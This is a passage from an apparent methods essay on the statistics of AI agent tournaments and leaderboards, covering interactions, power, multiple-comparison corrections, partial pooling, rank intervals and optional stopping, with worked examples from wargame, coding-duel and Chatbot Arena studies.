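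Both scales are valid. Percentage points are more useful to someone who wants to know how many wars sending messages would prevent. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a treatment affects two agents, because an agent near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. If a conclusion holds on only one scale, the report needs to state which one.

Chupilkin used only one wording of each prompt, arguing that there is no well-defined population of all possible prompts to sample from. That is true, but a researcher could still write five paraphrases of each prompt and check whether the treatment affects the agent's behavior more than the wording does.

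### Significant in one condition and not in the other

Finding a significant effect in one condition but not in another does not by itself show that the conditions differ, though many researchers conclude that it does. Gelman and Stern (2006) explained this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Gelman had given a simple example in a 2005 blog post under nearly the same title. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first effect is clearly significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two results are quite compatible.

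An agent's record can be statistically significant under one condition but not another, even when the difference between the two records is not significant. Suppose an agent goes 6–0 in open-ended games and 4–2 in games with deadlines. By the sign test, the first record has a p-value of 0.03 and the second 0.69. These results do not establish that the agent is stronger than its opponent only when there is no deadline, because Fisher's test for the difference between the two records gives a p-value of 0.45.

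Large differences between p-values can be misleading too. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to estimates that are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If these estimates come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

A conclusion about a model can depend on the language in which it was tested. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a fictional contest. A strike would guarantee victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent wrote the same prompt in four languages and ran each model 30 times for each combination of language and scenario. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs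 and in none of the Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs.

Touchent then tested Sonnet with each combination of prompt language and required reasoning language, using the scenario where the country was winning easily.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
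| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

This is a good design because the top row keeps the English prompt, so translation errors can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 percent. Touchent concludes that the language of reasoning drives the effect and the language of the prompt does not, partly because the drop from 93 to 80 percent was not significant. But in the other comparison between prompts, where Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, switching the prompt to Japanese reduced launches from 11 of 30 to 2 of 30 (p = 0.01). A test that combines both comparisons gives a p-value below 0.01, so the language of the prompt also mattered, though much less than the language of reasoning. Averaged over the two rows or columns, a Japanese prompt reduced launches by 22 percentage points and reasoning in Japanese reduced them by 65.

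The instruction to reason in a particular language also changed the results by itself. Telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate on the English prompt from 40 to 93 percent.

Five of the nine models seemed unaffected by language, but four of those five recommended a launch almost every time, which makes an effect hard to see. When the sides were level, Japanese reduced Sonnet's log-odds of launching by about 4.2. The same reduction would lower a model's launch rate from 99.9 percent to 93 percent, and GPT-5.2's observed rates in that scenario were 100 and 93 percent. Thirty runs per language are too few to tell whether Japanese affects GPT-5.2 less than Sonnet or whether GPT-5.2 just started much closer to 100 percent.

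The contrast between two Google models is more convincing. When the country was winning easily, switching to Japanese lowered Gemini Pro 3.1's rate from 53 to 13 percent and raised Gemini Flash 3's from 79 to 85 percent. These changes differ by 46 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 75, and the interval on the log-odds scale also excludes zero. Touchent reports only separate tests for each model, but in this case a direct test of the interaction supports the claim.

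### Four times the games, or sixteen

Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects, and Gelman (2018) explained how much harder in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose two agents play a total of N games against a common opponent, split equally among the four combinations of agent and condition, and let σ be the standard deviation of one game's result.

The average gap between the agents is the difference between two averages of N/2 games each, so its standard error is

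√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 games each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average gap. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of games, estimating an interaction as large as the average gap with the same relative precision takes four times as many games. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many.

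The next table applies this to win rates near 50 percent. It gives the total number of games needed for an 80 percent chance (the power) of detecting the interaction at the 0.05 level. Detecting an average gap of 20 points would take 196 games.

| Gap without deadline | Gap with deadline | Average gap | Interaction | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 | 10 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 | 20 | 784 |
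| 0 points | 40 points | 20 | 40 | 196 |
| −20 points | 20 points | 0 | 40 | 196 |

The factor of sixteen therefore depends on the kind of interaction one expects. Gelman considers the first row a reasonable default because a meaningful effect usually varies only moderately. In a 2023 sequel to that post, he points out that an interaction twice as large as the main effect needs no extra data to detect. A complete reversal is even easier to detect, because the average gap is zero and the whole effect is interaction. Payne's tournament is therefore limited by having only six games, too few to detect a reversal of any size, and not by the sixteenfold rule.

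*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same fourfold increases in medicine, where the required number of participants rises from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks.

The rule matters most when a researcher designs a tournament to compare agents and then looks through the conditions for patterns. A study with 80 percent power to detect the average gap has only 10 percent power to detect an interaction half that size. When such an interaction does reach significance, its estimate is, on average, more than three times the true size. Gelman particularly warns against using an interaction to rescue a study whose main result was disappointing.

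A follow-up study can have the same problem. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a study has 80 percent power to detect an effect. A second study adds a condition in which the effect disappears. With the same number of subjects in each group, it has 51 percent power to detect the interaction. If the new condition reduces the effect by 70 percent, each group must be four times as large to restore the original power, so an original study with 100 subjects in two groups needs a follow-up with 800 in four.

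Small differences between conditions can be hard to detect even with thousands of games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* found no clear evidence in 17,400 Stockfish games that the best chess opening depends on the player's strength. White's most successful first move was 1.e4 at the lowest strength setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest. However, a direct test of the interaction gave a p-value of 0.31 for White's moves and 0.84 for Black's replies, and two of the openings that ranked first at a particular setting led by a single game.

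White's win rate with 1.Nc3 was significantly lower at the highest setting than at the lowest, by 12.4 percentage points. But most of this fall was a main effect of strength, since White won less often with most moves at the highest setting, largely because there were more draws. The change for 1.Nc3 differed from the average change for the other nine moves by only −4.3 points, with an interval from −12.8 to 4.2.

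The chess researchers don't conclude that openings work equally well at every level, because their study had little power to find modest interactions. With 290 games for each combination of opening and setting, the overall test would detect a 12-point effect confined to one opening only about 39 percent of the time. For an interaction of 8 points, they calculate that each combination needs about 1,215 games to reach 80 percent power. The calculation can be reproduced as

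(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.08²

The first two numbers come from the 0.05 significance level and the 80 percent power. The 4 is for the four averages in the comparison, and 0.45 is the typical win rate. One such comparison takes almost 5,000 games. A chess engine can easily play that many, but 5,000 games as long as Payne's crises would produce about 180 million words of reasoning.

### Borrowing information across conditions

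With so few games in each condition, estimating each win rate separately gives very noisy results, while using one overall win rate assumes that the conditions make no difference. A hierarchical model offers a compromise called partial pooling. It treats the true win rates in different conditions as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the average, with the largest shifts where data are scarce.

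When the average is 50 percent, a simple version adds k imaginary games, half of them wins, to each condition's record:

pooled win rate = (wins + k/2) / (games + k)

The number k depends on how much true win rates vary between conditions. If their standard deviation is τ, then k = 0.25/τ² − 1. The table applies this formula to the series between Claude and GPT-5.2, and to an imaginary series with the same pattern and ten times as many games.

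| Assumed spread of true win rates | k | Claude's rates after 3–0 and 0–3 | Claude's rates after 30–0 and 0–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions treated as unrelated | 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| 25 points | 3 | 75% and 25% | 95% and 5% |
| 10 points | 24 | 56% and 44% | 78% and 22% |
| No variation at all | infinite | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

With three games in each condition, the estimated effect of a deadline is 50 percentage points under one reasonable assumption and 11 under another. With uniform priors on the two win rates (k = 2), the probability that Claude does better without a deadline is 98.6 percent. With k = 24, it is about 80 percent. Someone who expects an agent's strength to be fairly stable should treat the reversal as much weaker evidence of a real difference than someone who expects it to vary widely.

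In a larger study, the data can largely determine k. The model estimates how much the records differ between conditions beyond what luck would produce, and pools more strongly when that difference is small. The chess study used a method of this kind. At the middle setting, the leading White move came first in 74 percent of simulated repetitions before pooling and 53 percent after. For Black's replies at the lowest and highest settings, the estimated variation between openings was zero, so each of the ten replies had a 10 percent chance of being the best.

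Hierarchical models can also group data in several ways at once, such as by agent, scenario and repeated run. HiBayES, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, fits Bayesian hierarchical models to AI evaluations. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini as a tutor, used hierarchical regressions because the same people tested and rated each system several times, so their ratings were not independent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends non-Bayesian methods but describes Bayesian ones as more principled for small studies.

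For a tournament as small as Payne's, the main benefit of pooling is that it makes the assumptions visible. Two conditions and three models provide almost no information about how much win rates vary in general, so the analyst would have to take k from earlier tournaments or choose it by judgement. Pooling can also be too cautious. If a deadline turns Claude from a certain winner into a certain loser, estimates of 56 and 44 percent are badly wrong.

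Pooling doesn't solve confounding either. In Payne's results, no scenario appears in both conditions, so the games can't separate the deadline's effect from the scenarios' effects. A hierarchical model that includes both will still return an estimate for each, but the priors determine how it divides the difference between them. Ten times as many games on the same schedule would not change that.

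## What changes when many agents and measures are compared at once?

Payne's tournament is small but allows many comparisons. For each model, the paper reports a win rate, the share of games in which the model crossed each of four nuclear thresholds, how often its actions matched its signals, its average action level and its average forecast error. Comparing three pairs of models on these eight measures takes 24 tests. Repeating them separately for games with and without deadlines adds 48, and testing whether each gap between models differs between the two kinds of game adds another 24, for a total of 96. Testing each scenario separately would add 168 more.

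Suppose that no real differences exist and that each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive.

| Tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if tests are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 24 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 96 | 4.8 | 99% |

The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the tests are related. The chance of at least one false positive is usually lower when many tests use the same games, because false positives then tend to occur together.

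Adding agents, like adding measures, raises the chance of a false positive. If ten equally strong agents play six games per pair, a series is significant under the sign test only if it ends 6–0. That happens in one series out of 32, but there are 45 series, so 76 percent of such tournaments contain at least one falsely significant result.

### Choosing what to report

A paper that contains only one test can have the same problem. Suppose two equal agents play six open-ended games and six games with a deadline. An analyst who decided in advance to test the overall record would wrongly declare a winner 3.9 percent of the time. An analyst who looked at the results first, then tested whichever of the overall, open-ended or deadline records gave the smallest p-value, would do so 7.9 percent of the time. Both would publish a single test, so readers could not tell which method was used.

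An honest analyst who runs only one test still faces the multiple comparisons problem if different results would have led them to choose a different test.

Payne reports results at all four nuclear thresholds, but a writer who chose only one could make Claude look like either the most aggressive model or the most restrained. Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes (850 or more on the ladder) in 64 percent of its games, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.2 and 29 percent for Gemini. At the top threshold of 1,000, it is the only model with a rate of zero. The largest gap in that table, between Claude and Gemini at 850, has a p-value of 0.13 before any correction.

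The best protection is to write down the main comparison, the measure and the rules for excluding games before the first game starts, because no formula can correct for tests that an analyst might have run if the results had been different. Other comparisons are still worth reporting, but as exploratory results.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

When the list of tests is known, standard corrections are available, which differ mainly in the error rate they limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive.

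The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests, m. It works no matter how the tests are related, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the probabilities of the individual errors.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. The multiplier can shrink because, if the first rejection was correct, at most m − 1 true hypotheses remain to be wrongly rejected. If the first rejection was wrong, the family already contains an error, and further errors do not add to the family-wise error rate.

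The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It multiplies the k-th smallest p-value by m/k. Then, working down from the largest, it lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one after it. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

The next table applies all three to five invented p-values.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
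|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni leaves one significant result, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Holm suits a short list of claims that will each be quoted on their own, such as "this model escalates more under a deadline". Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of measures that researchers are screening for follow-up study, where a few false leads are acceptable. Bonferroni's main remaining advantage is that it extends easily to confidence intervals.

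For Payne's tournament, the obvious family is the three tests of whether each model's win rate changed when there was a deadline. The p-values were 0.061 for Claude, 0.061 for GPT-5.2 and 1.0 for Gemini. Holm's method multiplies the first by three, which gives 0.18, and raises the second to match. Benjamini–Hochberg gives 0.09 for both. The stratified tests, which allow for the mix of opponents, gave p-values of 0.05 for Claude and GPT-5.2, which Holm's method raises to 0.15.

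Holm's method is stricter than necessary here, because the records of Claude and GPT-5.2 share six games. A reshuffling test can account for this overlap by shuffling the results within each pairing, recalculating all three stratified p-values, and counting how often the smallest is 0.05 or less. That happens in 7.5 percent of shuffles, so the adjusted p-value is 0.075. This is a better estimate than 0.15, but it does not establish that deadlines changed who won.

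### Intervals for every pair

Readers of a leaderboard can compare any two agents, so it helps to report simultaneous intervals. With 95 percent simultaneous intervals, there is a 95 percent chance that every interval contains the true gap between its two agents.

Tukey's method provides such intervals when the gaps are about equally precise, as in a balanced round robin. It replaces the usual standard-error multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, based on how far apart the best and worst results of several equally strong agents tend to be by chance. The multiplier is 2.34 for three agents and 3.16 for ten. In Payne's tournament, the usual interval for Claude's lead over Gemini runs from −83 to +408 Elo points, while Tukey's runs from −131 to +456.

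With ten agents, an organiser would need about 2.6 times as many games to make the simultaneous intervals as narrow as ordinary ones. The organiser needs fewer extra games if only comparisons with one reference agent matter, because there are then nine gaps instead of 45, and a Bonferroni multiplier of 2.77 is enough.

### Too many tests on too few games

Dividing results into many small subsets and then correcting for the number of tests can make a significant result almost impossible. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play simple video games, with five attempts at each level. They ran 697 Fisher tests, each comparing two models on one level, and none was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

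Li and colleagues rightly blame the sample size. With five attempts per model, the p-value cannot fall below 0.008, even if one model wins all five and the other none. They add that correcting for 697 tests would push this above 1. That is true of the Bonferroni correction but not necessarily of Benjamini–Hochberg, which also divides by the p-value's rank. If 111 of the comparisons had been complete sweeps, all 111 would have been significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

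Pooling the levels gives a very different result. Across the five levels played in the game Escape, Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of its 25 attempts and Llama 3.2 90B won none. The p-value for this difference is less than one in a trillion, so it would remain significant after any realistic correction for multiple comparisons.

The same study tested whether showing a model its recent moves changed its win rate. None of the 55 comparisons was significant, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models are limited by spatial reasoning and not by memory. With only five attempts per prompt, however, no comparison could have been significant unless at least nine were complete sweeps, with five wins under one prompt and none under the other, so the lack of significant results is very weak evidence that memory makes no difference.

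### The best record is usually too good

The win rate of the best agent in a group tends to overstate its strength, and correcting p-values does not fix this. Suppose ten agents each play twelve games against the same outside opponent, with a 50 percent chance of winning each game. On average, the best record is 8.6 wins, a 72 percent win rate. In 18 percent of such contests, the best agent wins at least ten games, a result that would have a p-value of 0.04 or less if that agent were the only one tested.

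An agent usually comes first through both strength and luck, so the winner's record overstates its strength on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of games.

Even with only three agents, the winner's record can look strong by chance. If Payne's three models had been equally strong, the top finisher would have won an average of 7.8 of its twelve games and finished 8–4 or better in 56 percent of tournaments. Claude's 8–4 record is therefore about what we would expect from the luckiest of three equal models. Claude may still be the strongest, but its first-place finish adds very little evidence for that.

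Developers can deliberately produce a winner's curse by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that private testing lets large developers do this on Chatbot Arena (cited in Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

The simplest remedy is to pick the winner from one set of games and then play new games to estimate its win rate, so that luck in the first set does not inflate the estimate. If the organiser uses the same games for both, they need to move the estimate back towards the average.

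### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians think researchers correct for multiple comparisons too often. In 1990, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that real data, unlike random numbers, usually contain real effects, so correction causes more mistakes than it prevents. Two different AI models almost certainly differ at least slightly in every respect. If they do, a false positive in the strict sense can't occur, and the errors worth worrying about are getting the direction of a difference wrong or exaggerating its size.

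Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real effects harder to detect, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few dozen games. Someone screening agents for dangerous behaviour may prefer several false alarms to one miss.

There is also no clear rule for which tests belong to a family, and the choice can determine whether a result is significant. For example, GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold more often under a deadline, with a p-value of 0.003. A Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.012 if the family is the four thresholds for GPT-5.2, and to 0.036 if it is the four thresholds for all three models. If the family is all eight measures for all three models, the corrected value is 0.072, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

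Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that partial pooling usually makes separate corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction widens the interval around an exaggerated estimate but does not change the estimate, while partial pooling moves it towards the average.

Suppose the best of ten agents has a 10–2 record, and agents' true win rates typically vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. Pooling lowers the agent's estimated win rate from 83 to 61 percent. The probability that it wins more than half its games in the long run is 91 percent with pooling, compared with 99 percent under a uniform prior. Pooling therefore addresses the winner's curse without treating it as plausible that all ten agents are identical.

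As with pooling across conditions, it is hard to know how much to pool. In Payne's tournament, the three models won eight, six and four games. The variance of those totals is 4, and luck alone would produce a variance of 4.5 on average. A pooled model that estimated the spread of true strengths from these records alone could therefore give an estimate of zero and put all three models at 50 percent, but three records are too few to support that conclusion.

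Pooling also assumes that the agents belong in the same group, and deciding which agents to pool is much like deciding which tests form a family. Even careful pooling doesn't help if the analyst then reports only the most striking of eight measures.

The objections to correcting every comparison by habit are convincing, but they don't justify leaving any comparison unreported. A reasonable policy for a small tournament is to name one main comparison in advance and leave it uncorrected, use Holm's method for the few secondary claims, and treat the rest as exploratory, with pooled estimates where possible. Publishing the full list lets readers apply their own correction to a different family of comparisons.

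### Ranks need intervals too

Ranks are usually the most prominent numbers on a leaderboard, and they are estimates too. One way to get an interval for a rank is to start with simultaneous intervals for all the gaps between agents. One agent is clearly ahead of another if the whole interval for their gap lies on its side of zero. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number clearly behind it. The economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues developed this approach for rankings of places and schools. In Payne's tournament, no model is clearly ahead of another, so every model's rank interval is 1 to 3.

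For Bradley–Terry ratings, the statisticians Chao Gao, Yandi Shen and Anderson Zhang (2023) worked out how the estimated strengths vary and used this to build intervals for individual ranks. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) applied Gao, Shen and Zhang's method to ten ways of detecting wrong answers from language models. One of the ten had a rank interval of 6 to 6, which appears very precise. But the matches were simulated, with 100 per pair of detection methods for each combination of model and dataset. Some of the precision may come from the number of matches chosen, since simulating more adds no new data about the detection methods.

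*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of rank intervals in a real tournament between coding agents. In each turn, one agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the change without being told that there is a bug, and wins if its revised version passes every test, including hidden tests for the bug. Each match has 30 turns. Ten agents played a full round robin and an eleventh joined later for five matches, for a total of 50 matches and 1,500 turns.

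Minn and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the match results, resampled the matches 1,000 times, and took the middle 95 percent of each agent's ranks. Each model ran in mini-swe-agent unless the table lists another program.

| Agent | Wins–draws–losses | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex CLI) | 8–1–1 | 1–5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8–0–2 | 1–6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5–3–1 | 1–7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5–2–2 | 1–7 |
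| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5–1–3 | 1–7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4–2–3 | 1–7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 3–2–4 | 4–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 2–2–6 | 7–9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1–2–7 | 8–11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1–0–9 | 8–11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0–1–4 | 9–11 |

No two neighbours in this ranking are distinguishable at the 95 percent level, and any of the top six could be first, but the tournament does separate the strongest agents from the weakest. Claude Opus 4.8 has two entries, ranking between first and sixth with one program and between seventh and ninth with another.

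These intervals are probably too narrow for claims about new tasks. Each agent wrote at most 15 tasks and used the same ones against every opponent, so a lucky or unlucky set affects all its matches. Resampling matches does not capture this variation between task sets. Resampling also starts from the observed results, so a lucky lead tends to reappear in the resampled tournaments, which can make rank intervals too narrow when agents are nearly equal.

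Some of the uncertainty comes from reducing each match to a win, draw or loss. Kimi K2.7 Code ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro because it lost one fewer match, even though DeepSeek did better both at hiding bugs (18.5 against 15.6 percent of turns won) and at fixing them (91.9 against 90.4 percent).

Agents ranked next to each other are also hard to separate in larger datasets. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five attempts per task. An online analysis of its leaderboard compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents, resampling whole tasks and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It separated 77 percent of the pairs, but for 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours, the gap could be noise. Neighbours are harder to separate because their scores are the most similar. The analysis calls the unseparated pairs "statistically equivalent", but failing to find a difference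 does not show that two agents are equivalent.

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) measured how correcting for multiple comparisons changed the number of pairs they could order on a leaderboard of 50 agents. They scored each agent on a mixture of benchmark results, popularity, online opinion and software activity, and used past forecasting errors to set an interval for the gap between each pair's scores. With a 20 percent error rate per pair, they could confidently order 847 of the 1,225 pairs, or 69 percent. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a false discovery rate of 20 percent, that fell to 612 pairs, or 50 percent. Among the top ten agents, the share of pairs left unordered rose from 18 to 28 percent.

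The corrected list could still contain about 122 wrong orderings on average, because 20 percent is a lenient target. The result concerns whether one agent's composite score will stay above another's, not whether it would beat that agent in a game. Still, nearly a fifth of all pairs on this leaderboard had an order that looked reliable only without a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Removing a few results

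Another way to test a ranking is to see how few results must be removed to change who comes first. Huang and colleagues developed a fast method for doing this with Bradley–Terry ratings. It estimates how much each result contributes to the gap between two agents, removes the most influential results, and refits the model to check whether the order has changed.

Removing two of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to put the runner-up in first place. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the runner-up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are especially influential because a result moves a rating in proportion to how surprising it is, and the runner-up was expected to win easily.

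Other datasets required more removals. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7 percent), and a set of professional tennis results required removing 6 of 278 matches (2.2 percent). Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because its questions and judges are better. That is plausible, but the gap between the top two models also matters. If two agents are almost tied, removing a few results will change their order however good the data are.

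The method finds the worst possible removal, so it does not measure how likely the order is to change in a new sample. In Payne's tournament, the interval for Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 easily includes zero, yet by this measure the ranking looks thousands of times as robust as Chatbot Arena's. Removing two of Claude's wins over GPT-5.2 ties the two models for first, and removing the third puts GPT-5.2 ahead. That is three of 18 games, or 17 percent. In a small tournament, every game is a large percentage of the data, so the number of games removed is more informative than the percentage, and neither can replace an interval.

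## How many games are needed, and when may one stop?

Payne's 18 games between different models left almost every comparison unresolved. The number of games needed to resolve them depends mainly on how large a difference one wants to detect.

### The smallest lead a tournament can detect

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a study of a given size can detect with that power.

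Suppose an agent with a true win rate p plays n independent games without draws, and the analyst tests at the 5 percent level whether the two sides are even. If they are, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n, so a result in the agent's favour is significant when its observed win rate exceeds 50 percent by 1.96 × 0.5/√n. The observed win rate actually varies around p, and 80 percent of the time it lands above p − 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The study has 80 percent power when these two points coincide, which gives

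n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Elo lead | Games for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 80% | 241 | 20 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of games. The formula uses a normal approximation, and the exact sign test sometimes needs slightly more games, such as 49 when the favourite has a 70 percent chance of winning each game. If games resemble one another, the design effect multiplies all these numbers. Detecting interactions between agents and conditions usually takes far more games.

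Each model in Payne's tournament played twelve games against the others. With twelve games, the sign test has 80 percent power to detect a difference only if the true win rate is at least 87 percent. For a single six-game series, the true win rate must be at least 96 percent.

### What a significant result from six games means

Under the sign test, a series of five or fewer games cannot produce a significant result, and a series of six can do so only if one agent wins every game. An agent that wins 80 percent of its games in the long run will win all six only 26 percent of the time.

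Low power also makes significant results misleading. A sweep puts the winner's estimated win rate at 100 percent, 50 points above even. If the stronger agent's true win rate is 60 percent, it is only 10 points above even, so every significant result exaggerates the size of the lead fivefold, and sometimes the weaker agent sweeps.

| True win rate | Chance of a significant result | Exaggeration of the lead | Significant results that favour the weaker agent |
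|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.6% | 10 times | 23% |
| 60% | 5.1% | 5 times | 8% |
| 70% | 12% | 2.5 times | 0.6% |
| 80% | 26% | 1.7 times | 0.02% |

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error and one that exaggerates the magnitude of the effect a Type M error. For normally distributed estimates, it finds that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 percent, and that wrong signs become a problem when power is below 10 percent. At 80 percent power, significant estimates are on average 12 percent too large.

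Their main example shows that a large sample can have the same problem. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for everyone else (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under one percentage point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign about one time in five and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

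Gelman and Carlin therefore want researchers to calculate power from outside evidence about the likely effect, not from the study's own estimate. Someone who takes Claude's 67 percent win rate in Payne's results at face value would calculate that a follow-up needs 69 games. But that was the best record of three, so it is probably too high. If Claude's true win rate is 58 percent, a 69-game follow-up has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting its lead, and 80 percent power requires about 300 games.

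*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) argues that these two error rates are less useful than they seem, both for planning studies and for interpreting them. One alternative it recommends is reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would have been significant. For six games that is a 100 percent win rate, and for twelve it is 83 percent. These figures can be calculated without guessing the true effect, and they make the weakness of a short series obvious. But they do not show how often the weaker agent will come out ahead, so the two approaches are complementary.

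The paper also recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum that matters, because few real effects are exactly zero. Such a test needs more games. If an agent's true win rate is 60 percent, showing that it exceeds 55 percent takes about 770 games, four times as many as showing that it exceeds 50 percent.

### The audit that asked for 356 games

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, calculated that detecting a 50-point Elo gap takes 356 games per pair. A 50-point lead means a win rate of about 57.2 percent, which is 7.2 points above even. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent results can stray from its true value:

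probability of an error larger than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting ε to 0.072 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 356 games. The inequality holds for any independent results between 0 and 1, so it is looser than necessary for wins and losses. Under a normal approximation, about 185 games give the same precision.

The calculation also leaves out power. An agent with a true win rate of 57.2 percent will score above 57.2 percent only about half the time, so a test that requires such a score has about 50 percent power. The ordinary test needs about 380 games for 80 percent power. The two omissions nearly cancel, so 356 is a reasonable planning figure. With Hoeffding's stricter cutoff, 80 percent power would require about 620 games.

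In their own study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 1,855 games among seven models, in four games of bluffing, trust and communication plus an auction. Each of the 28 pairings, including self-play, played each game 10 to 18 times. Even with 18 games, the chance of detecting a 50-point gap is only about 6 percent, so they make no claims about individual pairings and rely on more than 100 games per model.

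The audit's more serious findings are errors that more games would not have fixed. A limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. In the bluffing game, this happened to 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 decisions. Wins over opponents playing these fixed moves had raised the other models' bluffing ratings by 43 to 176 points, in most cases probably more than the gap that 356 games are meant to detect.

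The first version of the study also reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at judging a partner's confidence. Removing the invalid data left only four models with both ratings. Two sets of four ratings can be paired in only 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. The researchers withdrew the claim because they could not test it with their data. For a question about how traits vary across models, the sample size is the number of models, however many games each one plays.

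A small study can detect a very large effect. When the researchers rewrote the bluffing game's instructions in plainer, more formal language, GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing with low cards rose from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. Each version had only ten self-play games, but GPT-4o mini's change would be more than three times its standard error even if all the decisions in a game counted as a single observation.

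### Stopping when ahead

All these calculations assume that the researcher fixes the number of games in advance. Playing until the result is significant and then stopping inflates the false-positive rate, because each check of the results is another chance to get a significant result by luck. This practice is especially tempting when each game is expensive.

Suppose two equally strong agents play, and the researcher runs a sign test after every game from the sixth onwards.

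| Maximum number of games | False positives, one test at the end | False positives, stopping at the first p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 10.7% |

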